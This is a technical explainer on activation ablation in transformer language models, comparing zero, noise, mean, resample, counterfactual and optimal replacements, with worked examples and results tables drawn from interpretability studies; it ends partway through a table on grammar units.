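# Zero and random ablation in transformer layers: what knocking out activations can and cannot show

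## What does it mean to knock out an activation in a transformer?

Ablation, or knockout, is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network a behaviour depends on. The numbers a part produces on a given input are its activation. A researcher runs a trained network on some input, overwrites one part's activation, lets the rest of the run continue from the changed numbers, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation does not change the network's weights, which are fixed after training and are the same for every input.

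Most of today's language models are transformers, and ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. An ablation is easy to carry out but harder to interpret, because the result depends on exactly what researchers overwrite, what they replace it with, and how they measure the damage.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table. The vectors have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth,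 the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and one layer can affect another only through it.

A layer consists of an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part contains several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of their streams, multiplies it by the head's own matrices, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information from one position to another.

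The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls each number that comes out of the nonlinear function a "neuron". The MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. Setting a neuron to zero removes its term from the sum.

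GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Its residual stream has 768 numbers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) retrained this architecture to study single predictions.

One layer's update at one position is

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_(l−1) is the stream entering layer l, a_l is the summed output of the layer's heads, and m_l is the output of its MLP. In most current models, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, note, the two parts run in series: the MLP's input is z_(l−1) + a_l, so it already contains what attention has just added. Some models, among them Google's PaLM and the Pythia suite, run the parts in parallel, and both receive z_(l−1).

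Modern transformers also normalise the stream before each part receives it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in Llama 2 and other models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both change only the copy that enters the part, not the stream itself. Ablating a large contribution to the stream usually shrinks the divisor, which magnifies the remaining contributions in the input to later parts.

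After the last layer, a final normalisation and an unembedding matrix turn the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logits into one term per head, one per MLP and one for the embedding, if they treat the normalisation factor as fixed. Each term measures what one part added, but finding out what the model would have done without that part takes a second run, because removing it would change the stream that every later layer starts from.

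### Ablation as an intervention

The activations in a run form a graph, with an arrow from each activation to those that the model computes from it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats this graph as a causal model. Researchers know the whole graph, including every weight, whereas in most fields the causal graph is uncertain. They can also set any activation and see all the others, but they don't know what the values mean.

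An ablation is an intervention on that graph, written do(A = a'). It replaces the rule that computes the activation A with the constant a'. This cuts the arrows leading into A but keeps those leading out, so everything downstream recomputes using a'. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists several common choices for a': zeros (zero ablation), an average, random noise, or the part's activation on another input.

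McGrath and colleagues worked with factual prompts, such as one stating that Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of, with "baseball" as the correct next token. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the attention part of layer 18 does for this prompt in a 32-layer model. The first run is an ordinary one and yields a logit for "baseball". The second run is identical up to the attention part of layer 18, where the researcher overwrites its output at the last position. The MLP of layer 18 and all of layers 19 to 32 then work from the altered stream and produce a new logit. The difference between the two logits is the total effect:

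TE = Y(x | do(A = a')) − Y(x)

Here x is the prompt and Y is the output the researcher measures. A negative effect means the ablation lowered Y. The total effect includes any resulting changes in the later layers, whereas the direct effect counts only the change that reaches the output without passing through them. Each effect is defined for one prompt and one replacement value, so a statement such as "layer 18 has an effect of −2" is shorthand, usually for an average over many prompts with a stated replacement.

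### Three meanings of "zeroing a layer"

"Zeroing a layer" can refer to quite different interventions on the update equation. A researcher may zero everything the layer adds to the stream, only its attention part, only its MLP part, or the stream itself.

| Intervention | Stream after layer l | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero both a_l and m_l (a skip) | z_(l−1) | The work of layer l |
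| Zero a_l only | z_(l−1) + a recomputed m_l | The heads' output and anything the MLP would have made of it |
| Zero m_l only | z_(l−1) + a_l | The MLP's output |
| Zero z_l, the stream itself | 0 | The embedding and the work of every layer up to and including l |

Skipping a layer is the mildest way to remove all of it, in the sense that the output of every earlier layer survives. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case of zeroing what every layer after a given depth adds to the residual stream, which sends the stream at that depth straight to the unembedding. Interpretability researchers use this method, called the "logit lens", to see what the model would predict if it stopped early.

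In a serial model, zeroing only a layer's attention output also changes the input to that layer's MLP, so m_l changes too and the measured effect covers both. In a parallel model, the same intervention leaves m_l unchanged, so the measured effect doesn't include a change in that layer's MLP output.

Zeroing the residual stream after layer l removes the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers along with layer l's own, so the resulting damage can't be attributed to layer l in particular. Zeroing the stream after the last layer leaves the unembedding with no information about the prompt, so the model makes the same prediction for every text. Zeroing it at every position after a middle layer has the same effect, because the later layers receive no information about the prompt. If the researcher zeroes it at only one position, later heads can still bring in information from the others.

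### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's most probable token is the right one. It is easy to understand but coarse. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct token, "baseball", from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy does not change, although the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) falls by about 0.4. Accuracy also cannot show further harm once it reaches zero. For this reason, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires a continuous measure that is not already at a limit of its range before a head ablation can support a causal reading.

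The logit of the correct token is continuous, but normalisation can distort it. Oskin points out that removing parts shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation divides by less and the logits inflate together. The correct token's logit can then rise even when the logits of competing tokens rise more. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, which cancels any shift common to all tokens. Oskin uses the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. A common shift doesn't affect the margin or the log-probability. On Oskin's own model, the raw logit and the margin disagreed about the direction of the effect 3 percent of the time in the median case. On models that other groups had trained, the disagreement reached 45 percent. Scaling all the logits still scales the margin, though it cannot change the margin's sign.

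Two further measures look beyond a single token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution p of the intact model with the distribution q of the ablated one:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Computing it doesn't require a correct answer, so it does not show whether an ablation made the predictions better or worse. Cross-entropy loss, often just called loss, does require a correct answer. It is the average, over a stretch of real text, of minus the log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it goes down when an ablation helps. Papers often report its exponential, perplexity.

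### Necessity, sufficiency and the keep-only test

A set of parts is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. The obvious test is to ablate the set and look at the damage, but removing any sizeable piece of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore subtract the harm that a comparable random set does. With S for the set and C for the control, they define

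necessity = (accuracy with C ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 90 percent intact, 80 percent with C ablated, and 20 percent with S ablated, the necessity of S is about 0.67.

A set is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. The keep-only test checks this by ablating everything outside the set and letting the surviving parts recompute from what remains. Oskin ran both removal and keep-only tests on single predictions, treating each neuron and each attention-head channel as a unit, for 46,080 units in all. At the median, removing the 13 units that contributed most changed the predicted token, and keeping only 8 units at the position in question, with all others there set to zero, preserved it. Eight randomly chosen units did not preserve it in any of 115 predictions. Oskin had already excluded the 12 percent of predictions for which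 the embedding alone gave the right token, with no units kept. The keep-only result is limited because the model processed the rest of the text normally, so the 8 units could draw on fully computed streams at other positions, and because the search for them used the known answer at every step.

A part of a transformer can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) raise this as a problem with testing parts one at a time. Oskin found this kind of redundancy when searching for sufficient sets of units. Starting the search from two different places often gave two different sets, and in a fifth of cases the two had no unit in common. Each set was enough to produce the prediction, so neither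 was strictly necessary.

In this literature, "random" can describe how the ablated units are chosen or how their replacement values are chosen, and an experiment can use either, both or neither. Li and Subramani use a random-unit control to test whether their chosen set, S, matters more than similar sets. They draw the control set at random from outside S, match it to S in size and in the types of part it contains, and overwrite it with zeros. McGrath and colleagues use random ablation, in which they fix the layer to ablate and draw the replacement value at random, using the layer's own activations on 15 other prompts.

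### Origins

The logic of ablation comes from the study of brain damage. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces it from Broca and Wernicke in the 19th century to the patient H.M., who could barely form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers applied the approach to artificial networks early, and by the 1980s, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they had shown that networks tend to lose performance gradually as damage spreads. Neuroscientists have also warned that ablation results can mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, recall an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. They found transistors that particular video games needed to start, though none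 of these transistors was specific to a game. In their own small game-playing network, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, while silencing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no damage.

The direct forerunners of today's transformer experiments date from 2016 and 2019 and used small models, mostly not language models of the current kind. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from image classifiers. Any deletion reduced a conventional 15-layer network to guessing, but hardly affected a 110-layer network with a residual stream, where deleting a block amounts to skipping it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in a translation model and in BERT,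 an early Google language model. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder self-attention, only 8 made a statistically significant difference when removed singly, and removing half of those improved the translations. The same year, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from another translation model, which lowered its score by 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. They trained a gate on each head while continuing to train the encoder, so the remaining heads could adapt to the loss. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to work without most of its heads, not that it would work without them if its weights were unchanged.

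## What should replace the activation: zero, a random value or something else?

A transformer component's output has no "off" value. Later layers process whatever numbers they receive, so every ablation has to replace the output with some other value, as Oskin points out. Some of the resulting damage comes from losing the component's normal contribution, and some comes from the new value itself. The proportions depend on which replacement is used.

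### The replacement values

In the formulas below, A(x) is the part's activation on input x, M(x) is the model's normal output, and M(x; a) is its output when a researcher overwrites A(x) with the value a. Most replacements require a set of reference inputs, D. X′ is a random input from D, and ε is random noise.

| Replacement | Value written in | Depends on the current input? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
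| Zero | 0 | No | Whether the model needs anything the part adds, including a constant |
| Substituted noise | ε, with mean 0 and a chosen variance | No | How much harm an arbitrary value of that size does |
| Matched noise | ε, with the mean and variance of A over D | No | Whether the model needs more than the part's usual level and spread |
| Added noise | A(x) + ε | Yes | How sensitive the output is to a disturbance at this part |
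| Resample | A(X′) | No | Whether the model needs this input's value rather than another's |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over D | No | Whether the model needs the part to vary |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a partner of x | Yes | Whether the part carries the feature in which x and π(x) differ |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | No | How well the model can do without information from the part |

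Zero ablation takes the least work because it needs no reference inputs. Li and Subramani used it for their main experiments but concede that zero is an arbitrary value and that nothing makes it neutral. Zero is easier to justify in a model trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that later layers in such a model learn to treat a zero as missing information. However, retraining a model with dropout for this purpose produces a different model, and dropout favors spreading each job over many parts, which makes the job harder to locate.

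In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) examined the values of individual attention-head output coordinates across many inputs. Most coordinates have values clustered symmetrically around zero, so their mean is close to zero. A minority peak elsewhere or have two peaks. The researchers suspect that a coordinate stays at a default value until the input contains something relevant to it. They therefore proposed peak ablation, which sorts a coordinate's values into bins and replaces the activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

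Noise can either replace the activation, which removes the original value, or be added to it, which keeps the original value as part of the result. The best-known use of added noise is causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. Li and Janson describe the method as adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times the usual one for each coordinate.

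To generate matched noise, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of a head's output over 96 prompts, then drew each coordinate independently from a Gaussian with those values. This preserves each coordinate's mean and spread but loses the correlations between coordinates. A Gaussian with the full covariance matrix would also preserve the correlations, but not other structure, such as two separate peaks in the distribution.

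Replacing an activation with noise reveals little about what information a part carries, but a random disturbance is a useful baseline for judging other interventions. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, compares the effect of an intervention with what any perturbation of the same size at the same place would cause.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model computed on a different input. If the two prompts differ in length, the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. Li and Janson use only the beginning of the other prompt if it is longer, and pad it on the left if it is shorter. Terminology varies between papers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use "resample ablation" for a swap with a deliberately altered prompt, as do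 Li and Subramani. Li and Janson call such a swap counterfactual ablation.

Counterfactual ablation needs a rule, π, that turns each input into a suitable partner prompt. In indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The partner prompt is the same sentence with other names chosen at random. In another task, the model must complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The first year in the partner prompt ends in 01, so that all endings are equally valid. Someone has to invent a rule for every new task, and there may be no good rule for broad behaviours.

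### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input, and partial if it is not. Zero, substituted and matched noise, resample, mean, peak and optimal ablation are total. Added noise is partial because A(x) is still in the sum. Counterfactual ablation is partial because π(x) shares most of its words with x. After a partial ablation, low damage can mean that the part is unimportant, or that the replacement still contained the information that mattered.

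An ablation that looks total can also leak information. Suppose a researcher computes a separate mean for each token position, and only one reference prompt has a 20th token. The "mean" at position 20 is then that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also leave the part's activation unchanged at the padding token that starts every prompt. That activation is the same for every input, so it reveals nothing about the input, and attention heads may rely on it when no other token gives a strong signal.

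Some experiments use a partial mean on purpose. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) used prompts containing either 50 copies of the symbol B and 150 of C, or the reverse. The researchers replaced selected heads' outputs on each kind of prompt with their mean over the other kind. They also zeroed the same heads. Zeroing can shrink the difference in output between the two kinds of prompt merely by disrupting the model. Using the opposite mean is a stricter test because it should move the output by a predictable amount in a predictable direction.

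### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on a task without a given part. They measure performance by how closely the ablated model's output matches the intact model's, usually with KL divergence. Only the part's activation may change, and the replacement must carry no information about the current input, which makes the ablation total. The best performance matters because all total ablations remove the same information, so the missing information cannot explain why one does more damage than another.

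They trace the damage to two sources, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can happen in two ways. The new value may be typical of some other input, so the model responds as if it had received that input. Or the value may conflict with the information in the remaining activations, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

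Two ablations can remove the same information from a model but change its output by very different amounts. For example, a classifier with two possible inputs might give label 1 to the first and label 2 to the second, each with certainty, and rely entirely on one part to tell them apart. If an ablation only deleted that part's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, at a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead writes in the activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

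To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation. Let L be the loss between the ablated and the intact output. The expected damage from writing the constant a into every run is

g(a) = E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

where the average is over the task's inputs X. The optimal constant, a*, is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest.

No total ablation can do less damage than this, and the proof is short. Let R be the value that some total ablation writes in, which may be fixed or random. Since R is independent of X, knowing that R equals a particular a says nothing about which input the model has received. The expected damage in those runs is therefore exactly g(a), and the damage overall is the average of g over the possible values of R:

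damage(R) = E[ g(R) ] ≥ g(a*)

A random replacement never gives a lower average loss than the best constant, because its average loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. This proof fails for partial ablations, because the runs that receive a given value are then a selected group, and the value may suit them unusually well.

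Li and Janson attribute the whole excess, damage(R) − g(a*), to spoofing. In GPT-2 small, they found that this excess made up most of the damage under zero, mean and resample ablation. Pochinkov and colleagues similarly separate removed information from added "noise", and expect the noise to grow as the replacement gets further from a coordinate's default value.

Optimal ablation has no general formula for a*, so researchers have to search for it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts at the mean and runs for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if 150 steps bring no improvement on held-out data. The search may miss the true minimum, in which case the measured damage is too high.

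The constant also has to be a value that the part can output. An attention head can write to only some directions of the residual stream, so Li and Janson fit its constant before the head's output matrix, which keeps the result within those directions. The best constant for one part also depends on which others are ablated. Refitting the constants for every set is impractical for methods that test thousands of candidate sets one after another, so Li and Janson developed a search that fits the constants as it runs.

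Some spoofing may remain even at a*. Suppose later layers treat the part's output as "yes" above a hard threshold and "no" below it. No constant can then represent "unknown", so g(a*) overstates the effect of deletion. A more fundamental limit is that optimal ablation measures the best performance possible without the part. This depends on what the rest of the model can do, and may reveal little about what the part does in an ordinary run.

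### A worked example

Suppose a part outputs 10 + s, where s is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Later layers subtract 10, so the intact model outputs s. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated output and s. For any total ablation that writes in a value R, the expected loss is

E[ (R − 10 − s)² ] = (E[R] − 10)² + Var(R) + 1

The last term, the variance of s, is the effect of deletion and equals 1 whatever the replacement. The other two terms are effects of spoofing, one from a wrong average level and one from random variation around that average.

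Zero ablation has a loss of 100 + 0 + 1 = 101, nearly all of it because later layers still subtract the 10 that ablation removed. Mean ablation has a loss of 1. Resampling and independent noise with mean 10 and variance 1 both have the right average but add a variance of 1, for a loss of 2. The mean is also the optimal constant here. Li and Janson show that the mean is always the optimal constant when the later computation is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error, but most computation in a transformer is not linear.

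Now suppose later layers use only the distance of s from 10. The intact model then outputs 1 on every input. Resampling replaces s with 9 or 11, and either value gives an output of 1 and a loss of 0. The mean gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1, and zero gives an output of 10 and a loss of 81. The optimal constant is 9 or 11, with a loss of 0, so deletion explains none of the damage under the other methods.

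| Replacement | Expected loss if later layers use s | Expected loss if they use only its size |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 81 |
| Substituted noise, mean 0, variance 1 | 102 | 82 |
| Matched noise, mean 10, variance 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |
| Added noise, variance 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual, partner with opposite s | 4 | 0 |

The noise is Gaussian. Mean ablation does less damage than resampling in the first case and more in the second, so the methods have no fixed ranking. Optimal ablation is certain to do the least damage, but only among total ablations. A counterfactual partner with the same s would do no damage in the first case, less than the optimal constant does, because it would give the model the right answer.

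The matched noise in the second case has the same mean and variance as the part's real output, but it still does damage because the part only outputs 9 or 11, while a Gaussian produces values between and beyond those two. The added noise in the first case does as much damage as replacing the activation with its mean, even though the original signal is still present. Two ablations can therefore do equal damage without removing equal amounts of information.

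### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing, a method that researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by resampling the activations that are irrelevant according to the explanation. The appendix to the write-up gives three reasons for preferring resampling to zero or mean ablation.

Zero and the mean may both lie where no real activation does, as 10 does in the worked example. Replacing an activation with either value can also push the output in a fixed direction, and whether this looks like harm depends on the test data. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives higher answers whenever an irrelevant part is set to its mean. Mean ablation will appear to hurt the model on data where its predictions are already too high, and to help it where they are too low.

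The remaining reason is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the model may rely on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model with three modules, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, it uses M3 in place of M2 and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero and mean ablation both trigger the switch to M3, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 doesn't trigger the switch, so the model keeps using M2's output, which is now wrong, and performance drops.

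By Li and Janson's definitions, most of that drop is spoofing, because the model can do nearly as well without M2. For the Redwood researchers, the drop is the correct result, because M2 is part of how the model normally reaches its answer. They disagree about which claim an ablation should test. The model uses M2 even though it doesn't need it, and resampling is the better test of use. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because a wrong value can do more harm than a missing one. A commenter in the online discussion *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* defends mean ablation on similar grounds, arguing that a resampled value biases the model towards one particular wrong output.

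### Why random replacements need many draws

One run with a random replacement shows the effect of only one replacement value. In the first case of the worked example, the measured damage from a resampled value is either 0 or 4, with an expected value of 2. The average over n independent draws has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.5 for 16 draws and 0.1 for 400.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found the same pattern in real models. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers put every replacement value v for such a neuron on a single scale, which they call the dose:

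dose = 2(m − v) / (A(x′) − A(x))

Here x′ is the partner of x, and m is the midpoint between A(x) and A(x′). A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

If the reference set holds equal numbers of true and false statements, a resampled value comes from the same kind of statement half the time and changes almost nothing. Otherwise it comes from the opposite kind and reverses the signal. Switching between +1 and −1 with equal probability gives a variance of at least 1, and Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

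Fixed replacements also give uneven doses. In the worked example, zero ablation gives a dose of −10 when s is +1 and +10 when s is −1, both far outside the normal range. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average over a balanced set. But when the neuron's two values in a pair are close together, the formula divides by a small number, and in Ahmad and colleagues' data the dose reached 5.1 in absolute value.

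More draws make the estimate more precise but do not remove the spoofing. In the first case of the worked example, the average settles at 2, although deletion accounts for only 1. Averaging over many resampled runs also differs from mean ablation. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, whereas repeated resampling runs the model many times and averages the results. For example, when later layers use only the size of s, the mean activation gives an output of 0, while every resampled run gives 1.

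When an experiment compares two versions of a model, using the same random replacement in both reduces noise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares a head's importance before and after other heads are removed, so it draws one replacement per head and uses it in both conditions. This prevents differences between draws from affecting the comparison, though the result may still depend on which value was drawn.

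If an experiment ablates several parts at once, the researcher must also decide whether to take the replacement values from one other input or several. Suppose two parts each output s, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and later layers multiply the two outputs, so the intact model always outputs 1. If both replacement values come from the same input, the output remains 1. If they come from separate inputs, the output is −1 half the time, for an expected squared error of 2. *Causal scrubbing* considers both experiments reasonable. Separate draws test the more specific hypothesis that the parts don't have to agree with each other. The paper advises against drawing every irrelevant part separately, because the model's activations should keep some of their normal correlations.

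### How the reference inputs decide what is removed

Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs. In the worked example, they keep the constant offset of 10 and remove s, while zero ablation removes both. If every reference input happened to have s = +1, the mean and every resampled value would be 11. Neither method would then change the activation on a test input with s = +1, however important the part was.

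In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences and tested whether the heads in the middle layer mattered. They chose mean ablation because a head that adds the same large vector on every input would look vital under zero ablation, even though it passes on no information about the input. When they replaced each middle head's output with its mean, the model's error doubled but stayed tiny, rising from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that those outputs depend little on the input.

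Miller and colleagues show how much the choice of replacement can change the result, using a small transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the token positions to an attention head. Zeroing this connection removes the positions and breaks the model, but resampling it changes nothing because the positions are the same for every input.

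Earlier researchers counted the connection as part of the true circuit, the set of parts and connections that performs the task. They found that three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, failed to recover this circuit fully. Miller and colleagues tested versions of the methods that ablate single connections, scoring them against the circuit needed under resampling, and all three recovered it perfectly. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, in the IOI task, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over IOI prompts suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name.

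A broader reference set removes more information. If all the reference prompts are Python code, a part's mean activation can still give later layers the information that the text is Python. A mean over general text mostly removes that too. In Ahmad and colleagues' analysis, resampling from general text amounts to zero ablation plus noise whenever a part's average activation on such text is close to zero. Reference inputs can also be artificial. Pochinkov and colleagues tried activations from random characters, random tokens and model-generated text.

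The number of reference inputs also matters. In the first case of the worked example, replacing the activation with its mean over n random inputs gives an expected loss of 1 + 1/n. With one input, this is resample ablation, and the expected loss is 2. As n grows, the expected loss approaches 1, the loss under the true mean. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect in a keep-only test of the IOI circuit, where the circuit scored steadily better as they averaged the replacement values over more prompts.

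## How much do results change with the replacement value?

Changing the replacement value can multiply the measured damage several times or barely change it. The effect depends on which part the researcher overwrites, how much of the model they overwrite, and how they measure damage.

### Six replacements on one task

Li and Janson compared six replacements in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers separately and measured damage as KL divergence from the intact output. For mean ablation, they averaged over 20,000 prompts. Counterfactual mean ablation, another of the six, replaces an activation with its average over the partner prompts, which contain other names.

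| Replacement | Average damage over all parts | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

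For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the activation with the best constant, resampling did between five and six times as much, and mean ablation did three times as much. All four methods remove everything the component conveys about the current input, so the extra damage comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers.

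The replacement value also changes how parts rank by importance, which would not happen if it scaled every part's damage by the same factor. The rank correlation between zero ablation and counterfactual ablation is 0.590, where 1 means that two methods put the parts in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. At 0.590, the two methods could easily give different lists of the ten most important parts.

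Li and Janson compare other methods against counterfactual ablation because its replacement value seldom conflicts with the rest of the run. They think it is probably the best earlier way to estimate the effect of deletion when a good partner prompt exists. But it is a partial ablation and can leave useful information in place, so a high correlation with it suggests that a method is consistent with it without proving that the method is accurate.

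Counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation for the median part, but more than eight times as much on average. Most of that damage must come from parts where the gap between the two methods is far wider than at the median. A researcher looking for large effects would be most likely to report those same parts.

### Five heads for arithmetic

Zero and mean ablation can also give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for one particular skill. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each separately would take 1,024 evaluations. They instead zeroed 100 different random subsets, each with about 2 percent of the heads, and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They then used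 a sparse linear regression, which gives most heads a weight of zero, to estimate each head's contribution, and selected the five heads whose removal was estimated to lower accuracy most.

Zeroing those five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, from 78.5 percent in the intact model. Replacing their outputs with means lowered it by 36.3 points. The standard deviations over four random subsamples of the data were 6.8 and 5.9 points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. On a separate arithmetic test, the drops were 60.2 points with zero ablation and 55.4 points with mean ablation. The average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either method.

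Bair and colleagues selected the heads by zero ablation, which favours heads that cause a lot of damage when zeroed, whatever the reason. If these heads had mattered mainly because they add a constant that later layers depend on, mean ablation would have restored the constant and most of the damage would have disappeared, but only about a tenth of it did. Two of the five heads account for most of the drop, and earlier research found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Their outputs therefore have to change from problem to problem, which helps explain why replacing them with a constant still causes most of the damage.

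The agreement may also come partly from the measure. A GSM8K answer is marked right or wrong after several steps of reasoning, and one bad step is enough to make it wrong. Two replacements that disturb the model to different degrees can therefore lower accuracy by the same amount.

As a control, Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads, which lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Their default replacement was zero. A study of grammar shows that a control can depend on the replacement value as much as the main result can.

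### Grammar units and a pooled mean

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) investigated whether language models use the same units for different grammatical rules. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 phenomena of English grammar. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. They tested seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters.

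A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. Overwriting it replaces everything the embedding and all layers up to that point have written there, which is a larger intervention than silencing one neuron. For each phenomenon, the researchers took 500 pairs and recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token. They selected the 1 percent of units with the largest difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, as measured by a t-test.

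Units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63 to 95 percent on average, depending on the phenomenon. The main finding is about agreement, the rule that makes a verb match its subject or a determiner match its noun. Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with units for other kinds by 15 to 23 percent, compared with 6 to 8 percent for phenomena that don't involve agreement. The researchers found similar patterns in Russian and Chinese. None of these overlaps depends on ablation. The researchers used ablation to show that the selected units affect the model's judgements, and tested this on the 500 pairs they had not used for selection.

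| Units overwritten | Replacement | Drop with selected units (points) | Drop with random units (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
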